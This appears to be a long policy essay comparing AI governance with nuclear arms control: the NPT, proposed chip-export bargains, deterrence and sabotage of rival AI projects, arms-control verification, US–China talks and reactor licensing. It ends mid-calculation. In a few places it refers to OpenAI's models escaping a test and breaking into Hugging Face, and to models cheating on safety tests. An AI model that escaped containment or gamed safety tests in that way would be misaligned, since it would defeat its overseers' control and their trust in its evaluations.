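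South Korea is the most useful case for designing an AI bargain. In the early 1970s it had a secret weapons programme and had signed the NPT without ratifying it. Canada refused to sell it a power reactor until it ratified the treaty, and South Korea did so in April 1975. It still planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, so the United States threatened to hold back loans for another reactor and hinted that the alliance was at risk. South Korea dropped the French purchase in early 1976 because it badly wanted the reactors and depended on American troops for its defence.

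Other countries joined after deciding against the bomb. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry before joining later in the decade. Such cases make the treaty's effect hard to measure, since countries that don't want a bomb are the most likely to sign. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that membership made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That is plausible. Signing did not stop determined governments in Taiwan and South Korea from pursuing weapons, but it let American officials cite those governments' own promises when demanding that they end their programmes.

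### The disarmament complaint

Many members without nuclear weapons say that they have kept their side of the bargain and the five nuclear-armed members have not. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen by about four fifths since the mid-1980s, to around 12,000. But most of the reduction came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow after Cold War tensions eased, and none of the five has shown that it intends to disarm completely.

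The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying. The main obstacle in 2026 was a sentence stating that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, never put the draft to a decision.

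Even if Iran had accepted the sentence, the countries without nuclear weapons would have got very little. According to Chatham House, the five nuclear powers had removed a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations. The United Nations summary lists other deleted passages, including one supporting a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February. Negotiators also cut a statement that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations if they neglected their own.

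Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Yet no government has left in protest. The treaty has survived a good deal of bad faith because a country that left would free its neighbours to reconsider too, and most members value their neighbours' promises more than they resent the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. But Iran's case may do more harm than the stalled disarmament talks, because two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that inspectors were visiting. Even if Iran had hidden something elsewhere, governments deciding whether to accept inspection will notice that inspection did not protect those sites.

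### Why governments agreed

The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to agreements sooner. Within ten months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Latin American governments, alarmed at how close nuclear war had come to them, began work on a regional ban on nuclear weapons and signed it in 1967.

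The NPT also depended on a shared interest between the superpowers. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and the United States worried that China's 1964 test would lead India, Japan and others to build their own. The talks stalled for years over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West Germans among the crews, then moved quickly once the United States gave up the plan in 1966. The superpowers gave up little by making the treaty's central promise, since neither wanted to hand out nuclear weapons anyway.

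Most other countries could not have built a bomb for decades, so they too gave up little, and each gained some assurance about its neighbours. The countries with more to lose took longer to join. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. France and China stayed out until 1992. China had denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly, and in the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium. Khan's network later sold a Chinese design to Libya. A non-proliferation agreement can work with a nuclear power outside it, but that power may supply the countries that the members are trying to stop.

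### Whether AI has the same conditions

The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face worried specialists, and eNCA's *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported security incidents too, but no AI incident has killed large numbers of people or destroyed a city, as the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima. A government can therefore still deny the danger of AI, which no American president could have done with the bomb. eNCA reports that President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

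AI also differs from the nuclear case in who is pushing for restraint. In the 1960s the two strongest nuclear powers pushed for the NPT and persuaded weaker countries to join. In September 2026 most of the countries asking for binding AI safety measures were behind in the technology, and the two leaders declined. Because those countries have little AI capability to give up, they cannot offer the leaders much in return for restraint.

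The United States and China have shown signs of a narrower common interest. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue on the weekend before Altman addressed the Security Council. Under it, each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Such notices would resemble the hotline of 1963 more than the NPT. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what would make AI stable and what they would gain from mutual restraint.

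Both governments would also be worse off if terrorists obtained a model that could design a pathogen or shut down a banking system. Their shared interest in preventing this is the closest AI parallel to the superpowers' interest in keeping the bomb from others, but acting on it would require giving up more. The United States and the Soviet Union only had to promise not to share weapons they already kept under guard, whereas developers in both the United States and China publish model weights. A rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models would deprive Chinese companies of one of their main ways to win foreign users.

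### Four proposals for an AI bargain

In 2024, Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed Chips for Peace, and Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed an "NPT+". OpenAI called for an American-led coalition in September 2026.

| Proposal | What members give | What they receive | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulation of frontier AI, international monitoring, records of advanced chips | The right to import those chips in large numbers | China, and perhaps the Gulf states |
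| Chips for Peace | Regulation of frontier AI, and joint limits on what outsiders can buy | A share in the benefits of AI | Countries that want an AI industry of their own |
| NPT+ | Latecomers forgo the most dangerous systems, and leaders limit how they use theirs | Fewer dangerous rivals, and some protection from the leaders | Ambitious latecomers, and the leaders' armed forces |
| OpenAI's coalition | Work on common technical standards | A say in the standards, and warnings of incidents | Governments that distrust American leadership |

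Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* bases its proposed agreement on the export rule in Article III. Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found compliant. A country found non-compliant could regain access by correcting the fault. Belfield expects members to enforce the rule because none would want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax regulation.

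The agreement would grow in four phases: a chip registry, then a chain of custody with random audits, then security features built into the chips, and finally a refusal to sell to countries outside the system. To check a chip's location, a server would send it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, and Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore in less than

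2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

A chip in Singapore would need only a millisecond or two to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Other features could limit how many chips a buyer can link together, or shut a chip down unless it regularly receives a new digital permit.

Belfield admits that his plan would divide the world as the NPT did, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Still, these countries resemble South Korea in 1975, since they want a product they can hardly get elsewhere and rely on the United States for much of their security. The comparison does not fit China, though Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer it a way out of export controls that it now faces regardless of how safely it develops AI. But in 2026 China held back imports of Nvidia chips that the United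 States had approved, so it is unlikely to accept inspectors in order to get more.

O'Keefe modelled Chips for Peace on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. As Hatz describes it, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-members. The commitment to share benefits fills a gap in the Secure Chips Agreement, because a poor country with no plans for a large data centre gains nothing from permission to buy chips for one.

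Sharing AI need not repeat Canada's mistake with India. A company can let foreign hospitals and schools use a model over the internet while keeping the weights, watching for misuse and retaining the power to cut off a customer. Canada could not take back its reactor or what Indian scientists had learned. This control lowers the risk of proliferation, but it also makes the offer less valuable. Article IV calls peaceful nuclear technology an inalienable right, while a subscription lasts only as long as the supplier allows. The American government used export controls in 2026 to keep foreigners from Anthropic's models, so a country with any engineers of its own has good reason to prefer a weaker model that it can download and keep. Chips for Peace would need a guarantee of supply that the United States could not easily revoke, and an American administration would probably refuse to give one.

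Emery-Xu and colleagues use "NPT+" for a non-proliferation agreement combined with rules on use. A few states would keep the most dangerous systems and stop others from getting them, but would also accept limits on how they used their own. These limits are meant to make the division between haves and have-nots easier to accept. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a club of advanced states could still deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime does.

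The nuclear powers have a poor record on that second half. Countries without nuclear weapons have asked for decades for a binding promise that nobody will use such weapons against them. The United Nations summary of the 2026 review conference shows that negotiators weakened or dropped the stronger wording on this promise. Rules on the use of AI would be even harder to enforce, because outsiders can tell where a nuclear weapon has exploded but often can't tell whether a model planned a cyberattack. Latecomers would be making a commitment that inspectors might be able to check, in return for a promise about AI use that inspectors could not check.

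OpenAI at first offered a clearer bargain. In July 2026 Altman proposed a forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He had raised the idea in June at a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit, Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports. At the same lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested cooperating on access to frontier models and trade in chips, with China excluded, according to an unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane, by contrast, had been open to including China.

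The proposal OpenAI published on 21 September was much more modest. An American government centre would lead work on standards with AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, India and Kenya but not China (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). The standards would cover how to measure AI's part in AI research, when automated research needs immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. OpenAI stressed that they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to adopt them.

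Almost any ally could accept this because it would give up nothing, but for the same reason it would hardly restrain a country that wanted to go faster. OpenAI had asked for more at home twelve days earlier, when *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. If the United States adopted such requirements and they spread to other countries, they could become the conditions for a later bargain. The September proposal, however, did not offer chips or models to countries that met them.

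All four proposals leave the leading countries free to keep developing more powerful AI, under whatever safety rules they accept. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would stop the leaders as well. Under their plan, the United States and China would head a coalition that limits large training runs and dangerous research while everyone keeps access to today's safe AI. This is fairer than the NPT, because the strongest countries would have to stop at the start instead of promising to negotiate later. But the two governments whose consent the plan needs would also have to give up the most, and both refused much milder commitments in September 2026.

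## Deterrence and arms control between rival powers

Some American officials would rather win an AI race with China than negotiate limits with it, and they cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Three months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a town the original project built to enrich uranium. Gibbons cites both statements in her critique of nuclear comparisons.

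### The Manhattan Project as a model

The case for racing is that superintelligence might give its owner a lead that nobody could close later, which would make coming second worthless. "If we don't win in AI," the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a journalist, "then it's game over." Ferguson, who argues for the opposite policy, quotes the remark in his Hoover Institution paper. Anthropic took a similar position to Bessent's in May 2026. It wanted the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and estimated that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry.

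Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether the speed of the race is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is before anyone has artificial general intelligence, when each government has to guess how far its rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, thinks speed is dangerous because companies and countries under pressure neglect safety and security.

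Even if Kreps is right, her argument does not support a new Manhattan Project. She wants openness as well as speed, and the original project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. A secret crash programme would leave rivals even more uncertain than they are now.

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to stop a race. Its scientists began work because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds. The others carried on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

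AI development doesn't lack money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Ferguson considers a scenario in which four American companies spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over the next five years. A government programme would mainly add secrecy and state control to an industry that is already racing. Hatz finds that many researchers avoid calling the competition an arms race because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

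Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison does capture one danger, the power that both technologies give to single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She acknowledges that a missile kills within half an hour, while a released model does damage later, when people use it to attack infrastructure or design a pathogen. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to order a nuclear first strike, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

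Her comparison is fair, and the AI half should be easier to fix. The main argument for letting one person decide on a nuclear launch is that a president might have only minutes to respond before enemy missiles arrive, and no company has to release a model that quickly. However, a company's board may not be enough of a check. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

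### Mutual assured destruction

Two countries have mutual assured destruction when each could suffer the other's heaviest nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker in return, so neither can gain by striking first. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, thought by 1968 that it would be enough if the United States, after a Soviet attack, could still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of Soviet industry.

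Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them. It has 50 left, enough for 50 cities. For the attacker, striking first does not pay if

r × D > G,

where G is what it would gain from the attack, D is the damage that retaliation would do and r is the probability of retaliation. If D is a hundred times G, any probability above 1 percent is enough. Mutual assured destruction therefore works even when the attacker is quite unsure whether the other side's submarines would survive.

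Deterrence also requires both sides to stay vulnerable. A missile shield that stopped 48 of the 50 remaining warheads might make a first strike look worthwhile, so in 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which left most of their cities undefended. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Netanyahu credited mutual assured destruction with 75 years of nuclear peace, but luck also helped. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He reported a false alarm, and was proved right within minutes when no missiles landed.

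AI could weaken this kind of deterrence if it helped an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute predicts that AI will also help the defender hide them, for instance with fake satellite images and underwater drones that imitate submarines. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would make a disarming attack reliable, because nobody could test one in the real world beforehand.

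### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI version of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to head Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", any country that tried to build superintelligence and dominate the others could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then covertly interfere with training and launch cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack and to build large data centres away from cities.

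In mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see, and if the threat works, it never has to carry it out. In the similarly named AI version, a country has to act on uncertain evidence against a rival that has attacked nobody, because by the time it has proof, it may be too late for sabotage. The closest nuclear precedents are therefore raids on unfinished programmes, such as the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

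A government would gain by attacking a rival's project if

p × s × L > C.

p is the probability that the project would succeed if left alone, L is what the government would lose if it did, s is the share of that danger an attack would remove, and C is what the government would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation. The table sets L at 100. Its other numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence needed depends on the kind of attack.

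| Attack | Cost (C) | Share of danger removed (s) | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference with training | 0.1 | 2% | 5% |
| Bombing the main data centres | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Bombing that leads to all-out nuclear war | 100 | 50% | never |

Covert sabotage has few enough drawbacks to be worthwhile even against a project that will probably fail. A government that believed these numbers would constantly interfere with its rivals' commercial AI. But secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, because engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was designed to look like mechanical trouble. It wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

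Bombing a rival's AI facilities would require much better evidence than a foreign government is likely to have. The Modern War Institute's article contrasts superintelligence with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, which American weather aircraft detected by catching radioactive dust in paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it. Superintelligence would leave no such physical trace, and its own developers might take a while to realise they had built it.

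Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics in 2025 that deterrence does not need perfect information. They said rivals could watch for a project that hands its research over to AI systems, and could learn about it by spying, since AI companies are poorly protected. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a rival that waited for fully automated research might be too late to stop what followed. Automated research is also a less clear warning sign than it sounds. OpenAI openly expects to automate a good part of its research, and no government is publicly known to have attacked it for that reason.

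Timing makes the problem worse, because p and s tend to move in opposite directions. With L at 100 and C at 20, bombing is worthwhile only if p × s is above 0.2. Early in a project, p might be 10 percent and s 80 percent, which gives 0.08. Near the end, p might be 90 percent, but s might be only 10 percent if the developers have copied the weights to other sites, which gives 0.09. Midway, both might be 50 percent, which gives 0.25. A rival would have to recognise this middle period before it ended.

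Great powers have also tended to see such attacks as very risky. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites before its first test and sounded out Soviet officials about helping. Satellite pictures of the test site left them little doubt that a bomb was coming. President Johnson's advisers nevertheless decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its bomb the following month. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but it now has about 600 warheads.

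An attack can also backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein turned a hesitant effort into a large secret weapons programme, as the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has shown. In this case, s in the inequality was probably negative.

The loss L is also open to dispute. Fearon argues that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, falling behind would harm China or the United States less than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume, so both would have less reason to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might still strike.

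Mueller lists three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protect the data centres, threaten retaliation, or give rivals something they would lose by attacking. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed and retaliation makes it more harmful to the attacker, so both would weaken mutual assured AI malfunction. To keep it working, the United States and China would have to leave their most valuable data centres exposed, much as the superpowers left their cities exposed in 1972. They would also have to let attacks on those data centres go unpunished, which no government is likely to promise. By contrast, Baum and colleagues, whose 2022 study Hatz reviewed, suggest that credible threats of retaliation could protect each side's AI infrastructure and let rival AI powers coexist.

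### How enemies limited their weapons

Washington and Moscow signed several arms control treaties while each kept thousands of warheads ready to destroy the other. The treaties required that each side be able to count the other's weapons, but not that the two sides trust each other.

At first the superpowers relied on satellites to verify arms limits. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, chiefly underground silos and submarine launch tubes, because satellites could photograph them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. The agreement did not limit warheads, because satellite photographs could not show how many a missile carried, and both countries went on fitting several to each missile. A limit on AI chips would leave a similar gap, since developers could keep improving their algorithms.

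The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because even one missile is a violation. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched, and short-notice inspections continued until 2001. The treaty later broke down over a new Russian cruise missile. The United States said the missile had a banned range, while Russia said it could fly only 480 km. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Neither a missile's range nor an AI model's ability is visible from outside, so a ban on dangerous AI could easily lead to the same kind of dispute.

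New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The method of checking combined several sources of information:

1. Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and bases. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.
2. Between lists, each side reported when it moved, converted or destroyed one.
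3. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts had to show how many warheads it carried.
4. Satellites helped each side check the lists and reports.

The negotiators accepted some inaccuracy to keep the counting simple. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

These methods worked as long as both governments wanted them to. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, though it said it would still respect the limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the Americans did the same. Trump preferred to work on a new treaty, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the two largest nuclear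 arsenals with no treaty limits.

AI is harder to count than missiles, and not only because software is difficult to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI often work in the same way and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors looking for military AI would have to search through a country's commercial and military secrets. Nuclear missiles have no civilian version, so American inspectors could count Russian missiles without visiting Russia's civilian factories.

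Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through special hardware, digital watermarks or safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This might help with purpose-built systems such as autonomous drones, but it would be less useful for general-purpose models, because armed forces use commercial ones. Ferguson quotes a Financial Times report that the American armed forces used Anthropic's Claude, together with the Maven targeting system, in the 2026 war with Iran. A foreign government would also worry about a commercial model that could break into a power grid, however it was labelled.

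A hotline requires much less of rival powers than a treaty, since it limits no weapons and needs no inspectors. The link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 used teleprinters, because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call through interpreters. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet Union might have thought that the United States was entering the war.

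### Sharing safety devices

Rivals can sometimes make each other safer without agreeing to any limits. In 1962 the United States began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with locks called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted.

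In the 1960s, the United States shared mainly the idea of locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, though people sometimes say it gave the Soviets the locks themselves. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the principle in a public speech in December 1962, and Soviet engineers had to develop their own devices. When Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States refused.

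Political scientist Jeffrey Ding explained this pattern in a 2024 study of successful and failed American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding concluded that cooperation depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A government can share a simple idea without revealing much, but for complicated devices, engineers from both countries have to work closely together, and each side risks exposing its secrets. An advanced lock sits deep inside the warhead, so explaining it may reveal how the weapon works, and the receiving country may suspect that the lock contains a hidden off switch.

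Some AI safety knowledge is simple enough to share between rivals. A company that finds a way to catch models cheating on safety tests could describe it in a few pages. Sharing how it trains a frontier model to obey instructions would be more like explaining the inside of a warhead. Unlike a nuclear lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, so an American company that gave China such a method would strengthen a competitor.

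### The case for détente

Ferguson wants the United States and China to move quickly to a détente centred on an AI arms control agreement, easing tension as the Cold War superpowers began to do in the early 1970s. He compares America's lead in AI with its atomic monopoly between 1945 and 1949. When he wrote in June 2026, China had no model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks Xi Jinping might fear an American cyberattack and decide to act first.

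Such a move would probably involve Taiwan and its chip factories. Ferguson, citing Eyck Freymann, suggests that China could, without invading, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. To reduce the danger, Ferguson proposes that the United States and China use their dominance in AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s.

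Ferguson's most debatable claim is that China urgently needs an agreement because it is weaker. He admits that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits during the Cold War until it had caught up. The weaker side usually fears that an agreement will make its position permanent, as Moscow did when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Ferguson replies that China is more exposed because the United States now shows less restraint than it did under Truman. But China's decision to hold up imports of Nvidia chips does not suggest desperation.

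The lead he describes may also be too short to support his proposal. He cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Once a developer publishes the weights of such a model, the two governments can no longer stop its capabilities from spreading. They would have to agree on limits before the next such model appeared, but the SALT I talks took two and a half years.

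### US–China talks in late 2026

Before the Washington summit of September 2026, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is," according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

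Washington and Beijing described the AI agreement in almost identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Neither text mentions inspections, limits on training or rules about models.

The incident channel could be valuable for the same reason Johnson's message was in 1967. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. A prompt warning would give China a reason to wait before responding. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. China has also ignored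 such channels before. In February 2023, its defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of the AI dialogue would take place in November, but by early December there was no public sign that it had. Trump and Xi did meet again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

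The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise is broader, since it would cover ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades. Limiting the rule to major actions would exempt those guns but require a definition of "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

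Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding also covers conventional forces, but it would be very hard to verify. An inspector could count the warheads on a missile, but to check whether an officer had considered an AI system's advice before approving it, a rival would need records that no military shows outsiders.

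Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on which AI incidents each country must report, how quickly, and which office will answer at any hour. Neither government would have to slow its AI development or let inspectors in.

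## Licensing, safety and liability within a country

A government can regulate reactors or AI developers on its own territory without its rivals' agreement. The United States has licensed private nuclear plants since the 1950s. The country's first law aimed specifically at frontier AI, a California statute, took effect only in January 2026.

An American company may not build or run a nuclear power plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. The company has to show that the plant is safe, and the NRC doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the procedure that nearly all of today's American plants went through:

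1. The company submits a Safety Analysis Report. This describes the design and the site, works through hypothetical accidents and explains what would prevent each one or limit the damage.
2. NRC staff check the design, the risk of earthquakes and floods, the company's technical competence and its emergency plans.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, makes its own review and reports to the five commissioners.
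4. A three-member board holds a public hearing, which affected members of the public can ask to join as full parties. If all goes well, the company gets a construction permit.
5. Before the plant starts up, the company submits a final report on its design and emergency procedures. The staff and the committee review that too, and only then does the NRC grant an operating licence.

Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for both permissions at once, but the NRC still has to verify a list of tests before the plant may run. After that, at least two NRC inspectors live near each plant and work only there. The NRC can also close a plant, as it did with Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

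Some of the researchers whose work Hatz reviewed want the same burden of proof for AI. Under "affirmative safety", a developer would have to show that certain risks stay below a preset level. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests phasing this in. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. Regulators could then decide separately whether the company may release the finished model. Approval to train and approval to release would correspond fairly closely to a nuclear plant's construction permit and operating licence.

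### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, as it should have. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam for more than two hours. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

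The Three Mile Island accident hardly harmed anyone outside the plant, because the thick containment building held in almost all the radioactive material. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues in writing that the same mistake could uncover a core, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island.

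Regulators and companies changed a great deal afterwards. Plants now have to telephone the NRC about significant events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type, even if nobody has been hurt. The NRC staffs an operations centre day and night to take the calls. It also expanded its resident inspector programme, and companies overhauled operator training and practised for emergencies several times a year.

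President Carter's commission on the accident wanted the industry to set its own standards of excellence as well. The companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's lobby group. INPO sends teams, partly made up of staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not the public, and a poor grade raises a plant's property insurance premiums. INPO also collects reports of mishaps and sends them to every plant, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches the people who need it.

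### How often a reactor core melts

Engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking it into steps whose chances they know better. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 30 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the operators have a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The chance of core damage by this route in any year is

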